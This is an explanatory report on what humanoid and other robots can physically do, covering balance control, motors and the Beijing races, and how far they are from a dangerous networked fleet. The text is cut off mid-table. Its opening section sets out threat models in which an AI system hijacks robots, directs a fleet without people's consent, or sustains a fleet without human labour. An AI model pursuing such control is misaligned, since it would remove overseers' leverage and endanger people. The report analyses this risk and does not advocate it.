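# What robots can physically do, and how far they are from a dangerous networked fleet

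## What counts as a robot fleet, and three ways one could be dangerous

A robot is a machine that moves under the control of a program and adjusts its motions to what its sensors register. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot more strictly as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks from the machine's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. Under these definitions, a mechanical arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". People commonly call both kinds of machine robots. This looser usage is more practical, since a person may steer a machine in the morning and leave it to its own program in the afternoon.

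Robots come up in discussions of catastrophic risk from AI because software alone cannot lift, cut or carry anything. multipliercg's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, observes that AI today causes physical harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate. Capable robots under AI direction could remove that dependence on people. How much they would reduce it depends on the robots' bodies, who or what controls them, and what connects them.

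### Parts and body types

Most mobile robots have five main parts. Sensors (cameras, microphones, gauges in the joints and sometimes laser scanners) measure the surroundings and the robot's own posture. A computer turns these measurements into commands for the actuators. Each actuator moves one joint and is usually a motor with gears, sensors and drive electronics. Each independent direction in which a joint can move is called a degree of freedom, and a versatile hand needs many of them in a small space. A battery supplies the power, and a network link carries instructions, software and video between the robot and its owner or maker. The company 1X advertises that owners of its home humanoid, NEO, can pilot it from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

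The oldest common type of robot body is the fixed arm, which is bolted to a factory floor and runs on mains power. According to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories had about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, most of them far simpler than the robots in viral videos. Wheeled robots range from vacuum cleaners and warehouse carts to machines with a torso and two arms. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports that consumers buy tens of millions of robot vacuums and mowers a year.

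Legs let a robot climb stairs and cross rough ground. A quadruped walks on four legs and is often the size of a dog; some versions have wheels on their feet, and some carry an arm. A humanoid has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, although some makers and market counts include wheeled bases. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) explains that most legged humanoids have to keep balancing actively, so if the leg motors stop, the robot falls down, possibly onto somebody. A wheeled base stays upright without power and costs less to build, but it cannot climb stairs. The remaining types are drones and self-driving vehicles. A driverless taxi has all five parts and fits the ISO definition well, although people seldom call it a robot.

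### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous operation

In scripted operation, an engineer sets the sequence of motions beforehand and the robot plays it back. On 7 September 2026, at a demonstration in Shaoxing, China, an operator started a program on a humanoid, and seconds later one of its kicks knocked the remote control out of the operator's hand. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) points out that the footage is no evidence that the robot intended this, though some viewers called it an attack. The sequence ended with something like a martial artist's bow. All of this fits a stored routine that kept running regardless of where the operator stood.

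In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. The Chinese maker Unitree released a video of such a system in November 2026. Operators wear touch-sensitive gloves and sensor straps on their arms, legs and torso, and humanoid robots copy their punches, running and finger movements. Unitree says the delay is 80 to 100 milliseconds, but UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how it got its figures.

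Autonomous operation means that the robot perceives, decides and acts on a task with nobody controlling its motions and no fixed script. This autonomy can be very narrow. A reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese firm Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and place them in a chute, at about 40 seconds per item. Galbot had to train the robot again for each new product, which the company says takes five minutes.

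One machine can also combine these modes. According to The NESS (2024), a sceptics' site, Tesla's Optimus humanoids walked out under their own control to serve drinks at a company event in October 2024, but roboticists recognised from the way the upper bodies moved that people were steering them. The site argues that nobody can teleoperate balance, because it needs moment-to-moment corrections that a distant operator has no feeling for. Software on the robot handles balance instead. The same is presumably true of Unitree's system, in which a humanoid copied its operator's somersault and landed on its feet.

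This division of labour is one reason a video rarely shows who is in control. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller from a team at Nvidia and its collaborators, which turns high-level orders into motor signals. The orders can come from a joystick, a headset that tracks a person's head and hands, a full-body motion-capture rig or an AI model. The same layer moves the legs in each case, so the gait on screen may look the same.

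A video can also leave the operator out of the frame. In *Estuve en IFA y me quedé impresionada con los robots humanoides chinos*, a reporter for the Spanish technology site Xataka writes that every robot she saw at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair, in September 2026 was run by a person with a hand controller. The operators stood in plain view beside the machines, but a tight shot of a robot would have missed them. This is an old problem in robotics. Hizook's *Being honest robot videos motion capture speedup rates and teleoperation* complained that the PR1, a Stanford research robot, was teleoperated throughout a well-known film without viewers knowing it.

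Labels would settle whether a robot in a video is acting autonomously, but makers often omit them. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six makers on 28 October 2026. Token Runner is a little-known site, and nobody seems to have repeated its count. The makers stated that the robots were autonomous in three videos, all by the US company Figure, and labelled a fourth in part. They made no statement either way for five, and the site could not check the tenth. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers to doubt that a robot is autonomous unless the company or a research paper explicitly says so. Viewers can still overestimate a robot when its video is honestly labelled. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility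 Robotics, says in the same guide that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a person who dances can do.

### Policies and vision-language-action models

A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings into motions. Today it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set during training. Many times a second, the policy π takes in an observation *o* (camera images, joint angles, perhaps forces) and outputs an action *a* = π(*o*), such as where each joint should be a moment later. The action changes the scene, the sensors register the change, and the loop starts again.

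Engineers obtain policies in two main ways. The first is imitation, in which people repeatedly teleoperate the robot through a task and training adjusts the network until its outputs match what the operators did. The US company Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI. Teleoperation is often a step toward autonomy as well as a substitute for it. The second is practice in simulation, where a virtual robot can try a motion thousands of times faster than a real one. But a policy that worked in the simulator can fail in the real world because of friction, soft materials and odd lighting, a problem Scientific American calls the "reality gap."

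A vision-language-action model is a policy with one more input, an instruction *l* in words: *a* = π(*o*, *l*). Given the same camera image, it should output different motions for "pick up the cup" and "wipe the table". In principle, a factory can then give one robot many jobs without a new program for each. Accepting instructions does not guarantee that the model can handle objects, places or tasks absent from its training data, an ability roboticists call generalisation or transfer.

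### What "networked" adds

A fleet is a group of robots that one operator, company or program can direct or change together. The robots can have different bodies. Four features turn separate robots into a fleet, and many products have only some of them.

The first is shared software. If every unit of a model runs the same policy, any skill or mistake that engineers add to it reaches all of them. Remote updates let the maker replace that software over the air. Central dispatch means that a server assigns the work, as when a ride-hailing company sends the nearest driverless car. ISO uses the term "robot cooperation" for closer coordination, in which robots exchange information so that their motions fit together on one task. Pooled data means that recordings from many robots are used to train the next policy for all of them. Tesla does this with its cars, according to Scientific American, and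 researchers do it with robots from different makers. The Open X-Embodiment dataset combines recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions, according to multipliercg.

Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) notes that home robots will need remote access for troubleshooting, which could also give an intruder a physical presence in the house. Robots vary in how much they depend on a network connection. A teleoperated robot becomes useless when the connection drops, while one whose policy runs on its own computer can keep working.

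### Three kinds of fleet

"Dangerous robot fleet" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in what the robots must be able to do.

A hijacked fleet consists of robots already in use that an attacker or an AI system takes over. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, describes existing robots as machines that may be one software update or hack away from an adversary's control. The owners have already bought, charged and serviced the robots, so the attacker needs only a way in and a short time to use them. The harm then depends on the type of robot. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid.

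A human-maintained fleet consists of general-purpose robots that work under AI direction while people still build, power and repair them. It would be dangerous because the robots could do work such as guarding, transport and construction without the consent of the people who now do it. Unlike a hijacked fleet, it would have to keep working day after day. The people who maintain it would therefore have leverage over it, because they could stop maintaining it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, while a person on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile, does the rest.

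A self-sustaining fleet, together with the AI systems that direct it, maintains and expands its own numbers and supplies without human labour. This is close to "self-sufficient AI", a forecasting milestone that Cotra proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. Repairing robots is a small part of the work. The fleet and its AI systems must also run the power stations, mine the quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build the factories. A plan for a self-expanding robot industry on the Moon, which Clark summarises in his AI newsletter, gives a sense of how many stages such a supply chain involves. It has six generations of manufacturing, starting with gases, crude alloys and solar cells and ending with locally made electronics.

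A fleet that maintains itself must also replace robots as they wear out. If robots last two years on average, a fleet of one million must build 500,000 a year, including every motor, battery and chip inside them, to stay the same size. In a human-maintained fleet, people replace the lost robots, while a hijacked fleet doesn't need replacements.

| Demand | Hijacked fleet | Human-maintained fleet | Self-sustaining fleet |
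|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Whatever one route of attack can reach; a single robot can be enough for a crime, a wide attack needs many in the right places | Enough to replace the workers in question, wherever the work is | Enough for all work in the supply chain, with production above losses |
| Dexterity | What the robots already have; driving, flying or blocking a road may do | Hands that manage most tools, doors and materials that people use | Hands or special machines for every task, including repairs that nobody foresaw |
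| Endurance | Minutes to hours | Full working shifts over months, with people charging and servicing | No end date for the fleet as a whole, though single robots may wear out |
| Repair | None | By people, with breakdowns rare enough for them to keep up | By robots, including repair of the machines that make spare parts |
| Connectivity | A remote way in, then a live link or enough computing power on board | Dependable dispatch and updates, or policies that work through an outage | The same, while robots also maintain the networks and data centres |

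A fleet that falls short on one of these demands can partly make up for it on another. Lee, who is skeptical of humanoids, grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines the robots operate, for example with bigger knobs. More robots can also make up for shorter working periods, as long as someone or something can charge and repair them.

The three standards require very different abilities, as a driverless taxi shows. For a hijacking, the taxi may need no new ability. Vermeer and colleagues describe attackers who disable autonomous cars to create traffic jams, or instruct them to cause collisions. An attacker who found a way in would need only a few minutes of driving, on a battery the taxi company had already charged. In a human-maintained general-purpose fleet, the same car could carry cargo between two sites, but people or other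 robots would have to load it, because it can only drive. Driverless taxis alone could not form a self-sustaining fleet, however many there were, because they cannot do repairs such as changing a tyre.

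## Walking machines from ASIMO to 2026

Robots can use wheels on roads and factory floors, but a general-purpose fleet would also have to handle stairs, kerbs and rubble. Until about 2020, engineers struggled to build a two-legged robot that stayed upright outside a laboratory. The examples in this section from before 2025 are too old to show what robots can do now, but they explain why robots now run so well and why running well is little evidence that a robot can do useful work.

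### ASIMO, 2000 to 2022

Honda began research on walking robots in 1986. Its first machine, E0, took 15 seconds per step and could only walk in a straight line, according to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*. A later prototype, P3, stood 160 cm tall and weighed 130 kg. In November 2000 Honda presented ASIMO, a much smaller successor. Honda (2000) gave its height as 120 cm, its weight as 43 kg and its top speed as 1.6 km/h, roughly a third of a person's walking pace. Honda chose the height so that the robot could reach light switches and doorknobs. ASIMO had 26 degrees of freedom, but only one in each hand.

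An operator steered the first ASIMO from a workstation or portable controller and pressed buttons to trigger gestures and hand movements, while the robot's own software calculated the steps.

Later versions could run. By Honda's figures, the 2004 model reached 3 km/h, with both feet off the ground for 0.05 seconds at a time. A year later Honda had doubled the speed to 6 km/h, although the robot slowed to 1.6 km/h when carrying a 1 kg object. The 2011 version weighed 48 kg, ran at 9 km/h and walked for 40 minutes on a charge. It had 57 degrees of freedom, including 13 in each hand. Honda's *About ASIMO* shows it hopping on one leg, running backwards, and twisting the cap off a bottle to pour a drink into a paper cup.

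Honda called the 2011 machine autonomous because it could choose its next action without an operator. It could, for example, predict where a passer-by would be in a few seconds and walk around them. Honda ran the demonstrations itself and gave no success rates, and an outsider cannot tell from them how much the staff had prepared beforehand.

ASIMO's most regular work was giving demonstrations. Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, counted 15,466 of them over 20 years and ended them on 31 March 2022, according to its *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* (2022). Honda retired the robot but continued its robotics research, according to The Japan News' *Goodbye Asimo* (2022). The company turned to "avatar" robots, which act for a person elsewhere, and Honda (2022) hoped to put them to practical use in the 2030s.

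### How a walking robot keeps its balance

The simplest way to walk on two legs is to keep the body's centre of mass above the sole of the standing foot at all times. Roboticists call this static walking, and E0 walked this way. It is safe but very slow. In dynamic walking, the body tips beyond the standing foot and the next step catches it, so the controller must distinguish a planned fall from an accidental one.

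Honda's engineers used the zero moment point, or ZMP. Honda defines it as "the point at which the moment of total inertial force is zero." In plainer terms, gravity and the body's own acceleration combine into a single force, and the ZMP is where the line of that force meets the ground. If one treats the body as a single mass at a constant height *h*, with horizontal position *x* and horizontal acceleration *ẍ*, the ZMP lies at

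*p* = *x* − (*h*/*g*) · *ẍ*

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². When the robot stands still, *p* is directly below the mass. If a mass 0.8 m above the ground accelerates forward at 1 m/s², *p* moves about 8 cm backwards. While *p* stays inside the sole, the foot stays flat on the floor. Once it reaches the edge of the sole, the foot starts to pivot over that edge and the robot begins to tip.

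A ZMP controller works backwards from this rule. It first picks the footsteps, then a path for *p* that stays inside the sole of whichever foot is on the ground. Next it solves the equation for the body motion that would produce this path, and converts that motion into joint angles. Real floors are never quite as planned, so Honda's P2 robot of 1996 added three corrections:

- Ground reaction force control adjusts the feet to absorb small bumps. It grew out of work on flexible ankles, which Yoshino (2000), in *Development of Humanoid Robot*, describes from inside Honda's programme.
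- Desired ZMP control takes over if the robot still tips. It accelerates the upper body in the direction of the fall, and the reaction pushes the robot back upright.
- Foot landing position control then moves the next step, so that the feet catch up with the body.

This method also produced the crouching shuffle of early humanoids. The robot puts its feet down flat because rolling from heel to toe, as a person does, leaves only a thin strip of the foot on the ground and gives *p* almost no room. The equation is also this simple only if *h* is constant, whereas a person's hips rise and fall with every step. The robot keeps its hips level by bending its knees, since a bent leg can still extend to correct the height of the hip and a fully straight one cannot. As a result, the knee motors have to work constantly to hold up the body.

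Model-predictive control loosened these restrictions. Many times a second, the controller uses a simplified model of the robot to predict the next moments of motion, typically a second or less. It searches for the foot forces *f* that keep the predicted state *s* (position, tilt and speed) closest to the desired state *s*\*, without wasting effort:

minimise Σₖ ( ‖*s*ₖ − *s*\*ₖ‖² + λ‖*f*ₖ‖² ), subject to *s*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₖ, *f*ₖ)

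Here *F* is the model and λ sets how much effort counts. The search also has to respect physical limits. A foot can push on the ground but not pull on it, and it slips if it pushes sideways too hard. The robot carries out only the first step of the plan, measures where it has ended up, and plans again, so if it is shoved, it plans from wherever the shove left it. Because the controller looks ahead, it can crouch before a jump. But engineers have to write the model *F*, and its predictions fail when a foot catches on a root or sinks into mud that the model doesn't include.

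Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with a neural-network policy that practises in simulation by trial and error. Each virtual robot earns a reward *r* for moving at the commanded speed and loses reward for falling or wasting energy, and training adjusts the network's numbers θ to raise the total. The important addition is randomised physics. Every virtual robot gets its own friction, body mass, motor strength and sensor delay, together written ξ, and many get random shoves and uneven floors. The training goal is the best average over all these worlds:

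maximise over θ: E_ξ [ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ ]

where γ, slightly below 1, makes early rewards count a little more than late ones. A network that walks in thousands of slightly wrong worlds has a good chance of walking in the real one, which is in effect one more variation. It copes with shoves because training has already penalised thousands of bad recoveries. It copes with rough ground partly because it does not need a flat foot or an exact map of the floor. If it also receives the last few moments of joint readings, it can react to a slippery surface from the way the leg moves. Its skill has limits, though. A network that never met a step higher than 15 cm in training may fail on one of 25 cm.

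This approach first drew notice with Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University and Agility Robotics that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. Jonathan Hurst, who helped build it, believes it was the first two-legged robot to control its own running gait outdoors using reinforcement learning. He recalls in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that perhaps six people in the field understood what this meant. Teams around the world now reproduce the method far more cheaply. His collaborator Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State, says the basic principles of robot walking have been around for a while and sees no scientific advance in recent races.

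### The DARPA trials, Atlas and cheap electric robots

The best public test of the older methods was the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started the contest after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where robots could do little of the urgent work inside the plant. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Operators directed the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

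Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The fastest, from the South Korean institute KAIST, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Many robots fell, some while standing at a door or reaching for a handle. KAIST's robot, DRC-Hubo, avoided much of this risk by kneeling and rolling on wheels, and the third-placed robot had tracks on its limbs. Of the three, only the runner-up, an Atlas, relied on walking.

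Boston Dynamics had built Atlas for this contest. The first version, from 2013, stood almost 1.9 m tall and weighed about 150 kg. Its hydraulic drive, which moved the joints with pressurised oil, produced great force for its size but was noisy and leaked. A smaller version walked through snow in 2016, did a backflip in 2017 and ran an obstacle course in 2021. The obstacle run showed excellent balance, but engineers had designed the moves in advance, and model-predictive control adjusted them as the robot ran. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in April 2024 and replaced it with an electric one, whose joints can turn further than a person's.

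Cheap electric machines probably mattered more for the size of any future fleet. Boston Dynamics put its four-legged Spot on sale in 2020 for about $75,000. Within three years Unitree was selling a much smaller quadruped from about $1,600, and in 2024 it introduced a humanoid, the G1, from about $16,000. By 2025 Noetix, a smaller Beijing company, had orders for 700 humanoids at $6,000 each, which Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes as below the market rate. At these prices, a university group or a start-up could buy a body and concentrate on the software. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that Chinese makers were shipping humanoids in the tens of thousands by 2026.

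### The Beijing half-marathons of 2025 and 2026

Teams entered humanoid robots in half-marathons (21.1 km) in Beijing's E-Town district in April 2025 and April 2026. The results are unusually easy to compare because the distance stayed the same and the organisers timed the robots in public.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra, from the institute X-Humanoid | Lightning, from the phone maker Honor |
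| Winning time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Teams | About 20 | More than 100 |
| Teams that finished | 6 | 47 |
| Winner's falls | One | One, after it hit a barricade |
| Winner's battery changes | Three | One |
| How the winner found its way | Followed a team member who wore a signalling device | Autonomous navigation on a course mapped beforehand |
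| Other entrants | Mostly on joysticks | About 40 per cent of the field autonomous |

In the 2025 race, one robot lost its head, another lay in pieces on the track, and Bloomberg counted only four finishers within the four-hour limit. Five of the six finishing teams substituted robots along the way, one of them up to five times, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025). The exception was X-Humanoid, whose technical chief told Asia Times that the team used a single robot throughout and that its one fall came from a battery failure.

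A year later, Lightning beat the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds by almost seven minutes. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished ahead of it in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomy, which raised that robot's time to about 58 minutes. Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) describes the winner, Lightning, as "telecontrolled". It probably confuses the two robots, since both the Associated Press and Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) put the winner in the autonomous class.

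It is unclear how much that autonomy involved. The robots had their own lane, separate from the 12,000 human runners. Teams had rehearsed the course, and support crews followed behind. *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (Li, 2026) says that even the autonomous class allowed people to step in, although only in four defined situations. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning ran into a barricade near the end and fell, and people helped it up. Fern calls this specialised autonomy and compares it to a car that can keep to its lane. Accounts of the course also differ. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) lists more than ten types of terrain, including slopes and narrow sections, while *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?* (Chenxi, 2026) calls both years' courses flat and says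 that the robots have yet to be tested on slopes and stairs.

The gain in reliability may matter more than the gain in speed. Liu and Hu (2026) report in *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* that the share of teams that finished rose from about 30 per cent to over 45 per cent. More than half of the specially prepared machines still failed to cover 21 km of road. Chenxi reports that battery changes fell from three or four minutes to ten seconds, and that joints ran at about 60 °C instead of 70 to 80 °C. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors could already manage short runs and that cooling was the bottleneck over longer ones. Honor cooled its motors by pumping liquid through them, which is useful for any robot that has to work for hours.

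### The robot games of August 2026

The second World Humanoid Robot Games brought 2,056 robots from 666 teams to Beijing's speed-skating stadium, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). A new version of Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the first evening. The same model later ran 8.86 and then 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. It also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds and the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes and 21.6 seconds, both far faster than the human records. Another robot cleared 2.88 m in the standing high jump, up from a best of 0.95 m a year earlier. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) points out that the human record of 2.45 m is for a different event, which allows a run-up.

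The sprinters' improvement over a year is harder to measure, because Global Times printed two figures for the best 100 metres of 2025. *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives 21.50 seconds, and *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives "over 12 seconds". The two may refer to different classes of robot. By either figure, the fall to 8.64 seconds was more than a quarter.

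The 100-metre final was fast, but several sprinters, including the champion, ran straight into a padded barrier at the finish. Some gave off sparks, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes helpers carrying nearly all the sprinters away on stretchers. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the winning machines were "barely humanoid". To save weight, their builders had removed wrists, hands and many joints in the arms, hips and ankles, and the sprinters could not stop without crashing. Walter still considers locomotion "mostly solved". That seems right for running forward on known ground, but locomotion also includes stopping, and a robot that needs a padded wall to stop could not work near people.

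In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, takes a more generous view of the sprint. He calls it a significant milestone because balance, impacts and mechanical strength all become harder to manage as speed rises. He says such a machine would be useful if it could stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on with the job.

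### ASIMO beside the machines of 2026

The table compares the last ASIMO with two racing robots and two general-purpose humanoids. The racers' speeds are averages from timed races, and the figures for the G1 and the electric Atlas come from their makers. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | ASIMO (2011) | Lightning | Tiangong Ultra | Unitree G1 | Electric Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 48 kg | – | 55 kg (2025 version) | About 35 kg | About 90 kg |
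| Speed | 9 km/h | 25 km/h over 21 km | 42 km/h over 100 m (2026 version) | About 7 km/h | – |
| Degrees of freedom | 57 | No hands | No wrists or hands (2026 version) | 23 to 43 | 56 |
| Price | Never on general sale | – | – | From about $16,000 in 2024 | – |
| Running time | 40 min walking | About 25 min per battery at race pace | About 40 min per battery in the 2025 race | About 2 h | About 4 h |

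ASIMO had more degrees of freedom than any of the others, and almost half of them were in its hands. The main changes since 2011 are in speed, price and durability. The racing robots gained some of their speed by giving up parts that a working robot needs. Ding explains that a runner loses energy every time a foot strikes the ground, so the fastest designs combine huge hip and knee motors with very light shins and feet. Their arms are just large enough to help with balance.

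Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, dismisses the half-marathon as "just a stupid publicity stunt". His argument is close to Hurst's point about dancing humanoids, that people mistake performance for competence. A robot that finishes 21 km on a mapped and empty lane has not shown that it could get through a crowd. Brooks says he would be amazed by a robot that ran safely among the other runners. Fern would find it scientifically interesting if a robot could squeeze through an unfamiliar market without hitting anyone. No robot attempted either in the Beijing race.

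Brooks is right about competence, but the races are still relevant to the three kinds of fleet. They suggest that legs will not keep a hijacked fleet from reaching a place over ordinary paved ground. A heavy machine that runs fast and stops badly is also dangerous even without any skill. The races are much weaker evidence about a human-maintained fleet, which would have to work whole shifts. A robot with a 25-minute battery and a crew driving behind it is far from able to do that. Hurst told the Associated Press that he will measure progress by humanoids that work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and earn money there.

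The Atlas that came second in DARPA's 2015 finals finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. In that time it drove a vehicle, opened a door, turned a valve, cut through a wall and climbed stairs, though it moved slowly and people made most of the decisions. Lightning, which has no hands and so could not turn a valve, ran 21 km in Beijing in exactly the same time.

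## Motors, hands and batteries: what measurements show

Honor pumped liquid through Lightning's motors to cool them, because an electric motor heats up when it pushes hard, and the heat grows much faster than the force. Videos seldom show this heat limit, since a robot can finish a stunt before its motors overheat. Engineers can measure it on a test bench, along with hand strength and battery energy. Makers of humanoids publish few such measurements, so the best guides are basic physics, one proposed test standard, and the makers' own claims.

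### Torque, speed and heat

Torque is turning force. A push of 10 newtons (N) at the end of a one-metre lever produces 10 newton metres (Nm). In the simplest model of an electric motor, torque τ is proportional to the current *I*, and the spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply voltage *V*:

τ = *k* · *I* and *V* = *I* · *R* + *k* · ω

Here *R* is the electrical resistance of the windings, ω is the speed in radians per second (a full turn is about 6.3 radians), and *k* is a constant of the motor. Together the two equations give

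τ = (*k*/*R*) · (*V* − *k* · ω)

Torque is highest at standstill and falls in a straight line to zero at the top speed, *V*/*k*. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so it is zero at standstill and at top speed, and peaks at half the top speed. A motor therefore can't deliver the peak torque and the top speed listed on its data sheet at the same time.

The heat in the windings is

*P*(heat) = *I*² · *R* = (τ/*k*)² · *R*

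Doubling a motor's torque quadruples the heat it produces. This heat does not depend on speed, so a robot that holds a box still, or stands with bent knees like the early humanoids, heats its motors even though it does no mechanical work.

For a short burst, the time until the motor overheats is roughly *t* = *C* · Δ*T* / (*I*² · *R*), where *C* is the energy needed to warm the windings by one degree, Δ*T* is the temperature rise they can tolerate, *I* is the current and *R* is the windings' resistance. Suppose a motor can shed 40 watts of heat indefinitely, and its windings take 100 joules per degree and can safely warm by 60 degrees. At three times its continuous torque, the motor produces 360 watts of heat and overheats in about 17 seconds; at five times, it overheats in 6 seconds. Copper's resistance also rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, so a hot motor produces more heat for the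 same torque.

Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, warns that published peak-torque figures often reflect bursts of less than half a second, while climbing stairs or lifting boxes takes minutes of sustained torque. A robot that lifts a heavy box once on film may be unable to lift one every ten seconds. Better cooling helps, but removing four times as much heat only doubles the torque a motor can sustain.

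### Gears, screws and hydraulics

A motor small enough to fit in a limb spins fast but produces little torque, so most robots put gears between the motor and the joint. With a gear ratio *N*, the joint turns at 1/*N* of the motor's speed and gets *N* times its torque, minus friction. For a given torque at the joint, the motor needs 1/*N* of the current it would need without gears and produces 1/*N*² of the heat.

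The drawback is inertia. If the joint accelerates at a rate α, the motor's rotor has to accelerate at *N*α. With a rotor inertia *J*, that takes a motor torque of *JN*α, which the gears multiply by *N* again on the way to the joint. Anyone who pushes against the joint feels an inertia of

*J*(felt) = *N*² · *J*

Doubling the gear ratio cuts the motor's heat to a quarter but quadruples the inertia the rotor adds to the joint. A rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² adds 0.005 kg·m² through a 10:1 gear and 0.5 kg·m² through a 100:1 gear. By comparison, a person's forearm and hand have roughly 0.07 kg·m² about the elbow. An arm with the 100:1 gear would strike a bystander as if it were several times heavier than it looks, because of the small rotor spinning inside it.

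| Drive | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| High-ratio gears, often 50:1 or more | Small motor, little heat when holding a load, precise positioning | High felt inertia and friction, shocks reach the gear teeth |
| Low-ratio drives, often 6:1 to 10:1 | Joint gives way when pushed, quick control of force | Large motor, much heat when holding a load |
| Roller screws | Very large straight-line force in a slim limb | High felt inertia, costly precision parts |
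| Hydraulics | Highest force for the size, can hold a load without heating the joint | Pump, hoses, leaks, noise and maintenance |

A roller screw turns rotation into a straight push using small threaded rollers between a rod and a nut. Its force is *F* = 2πητ/ℓ, where τ is the motor torque, η is the efficiency and ℓ is the distance the rod moves per turn. A torque of one newton metre, a travel of 5 mm per turn and 85 per cent efficiency give about 1,070 N, enough to hold up 109 kg. The rule about inertia also applies, so the small rotor from the last example would resist a push on the rod like a mass of 79 kg.

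In a hydraulic joint, force equals oil pressure times piston area, so 200 bar on a 5 cm² piston gives 10,000 N. The joint can hold that load with a closed valve and no current. The first Atlas got its strength from hydraulics, but Boston Dynamics (2026) describes the production version, unveiled that January, as fully electric. Electric drive was probably the right choice for a fleet, since hydraulic hoses and seals add parts that need servicing.

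Low-ratio drives also make it easier to estimate force, which matters for hands and arms. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, so software can estimate how hard a joint is pressing from the current alone. Friction in a high-ratio gear makes this estimate less accurate. Sunbeam cites comparisons in which cycloidal and planetary gears wasted less energy and were easier to turn backwards than strain-wave gears, the compact high-ratio type common in robot arms, but strain-wave gears were more precise.

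### A test for "human-level" joints

Makers often call their actuators "human-level" without saying at what angle, at what speed or for how long. M. Sunbeam of Teragon Research proposes a test that would specify all three. The test starts from published measurements of people, scaled to a man of 75 kg and 1.75 m. In a normal walking step, his ankle delivers 190 to 260 watts while turning at 8 to 12 radians per second. His knee needs about 75 Nm to climb stairs and 225 to 255 Nm to lift a box from the floor. His hand can open and close four to six times a second.

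A tester then mounts the robot's joint on a dynamometer, a machine that turns it at a set speed while measuring its torque. After a warm-up of three to five minutes, the tester raises the torque at each combination of angle and speed that a person uses in the task. The result is the largest torque that the joint holds for at least ten seconds without its temperature climbing faster than 0.5 °C per second. Six factors, each between 0 and 1, make up the score of a joint:

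| Factor | What the tester measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Range of motion | Share of the angles a person uses that the joint can reach | 0.10 |
| Degrees of freedom | Share of the necessary directions that the robot can move independently | 0.10 |
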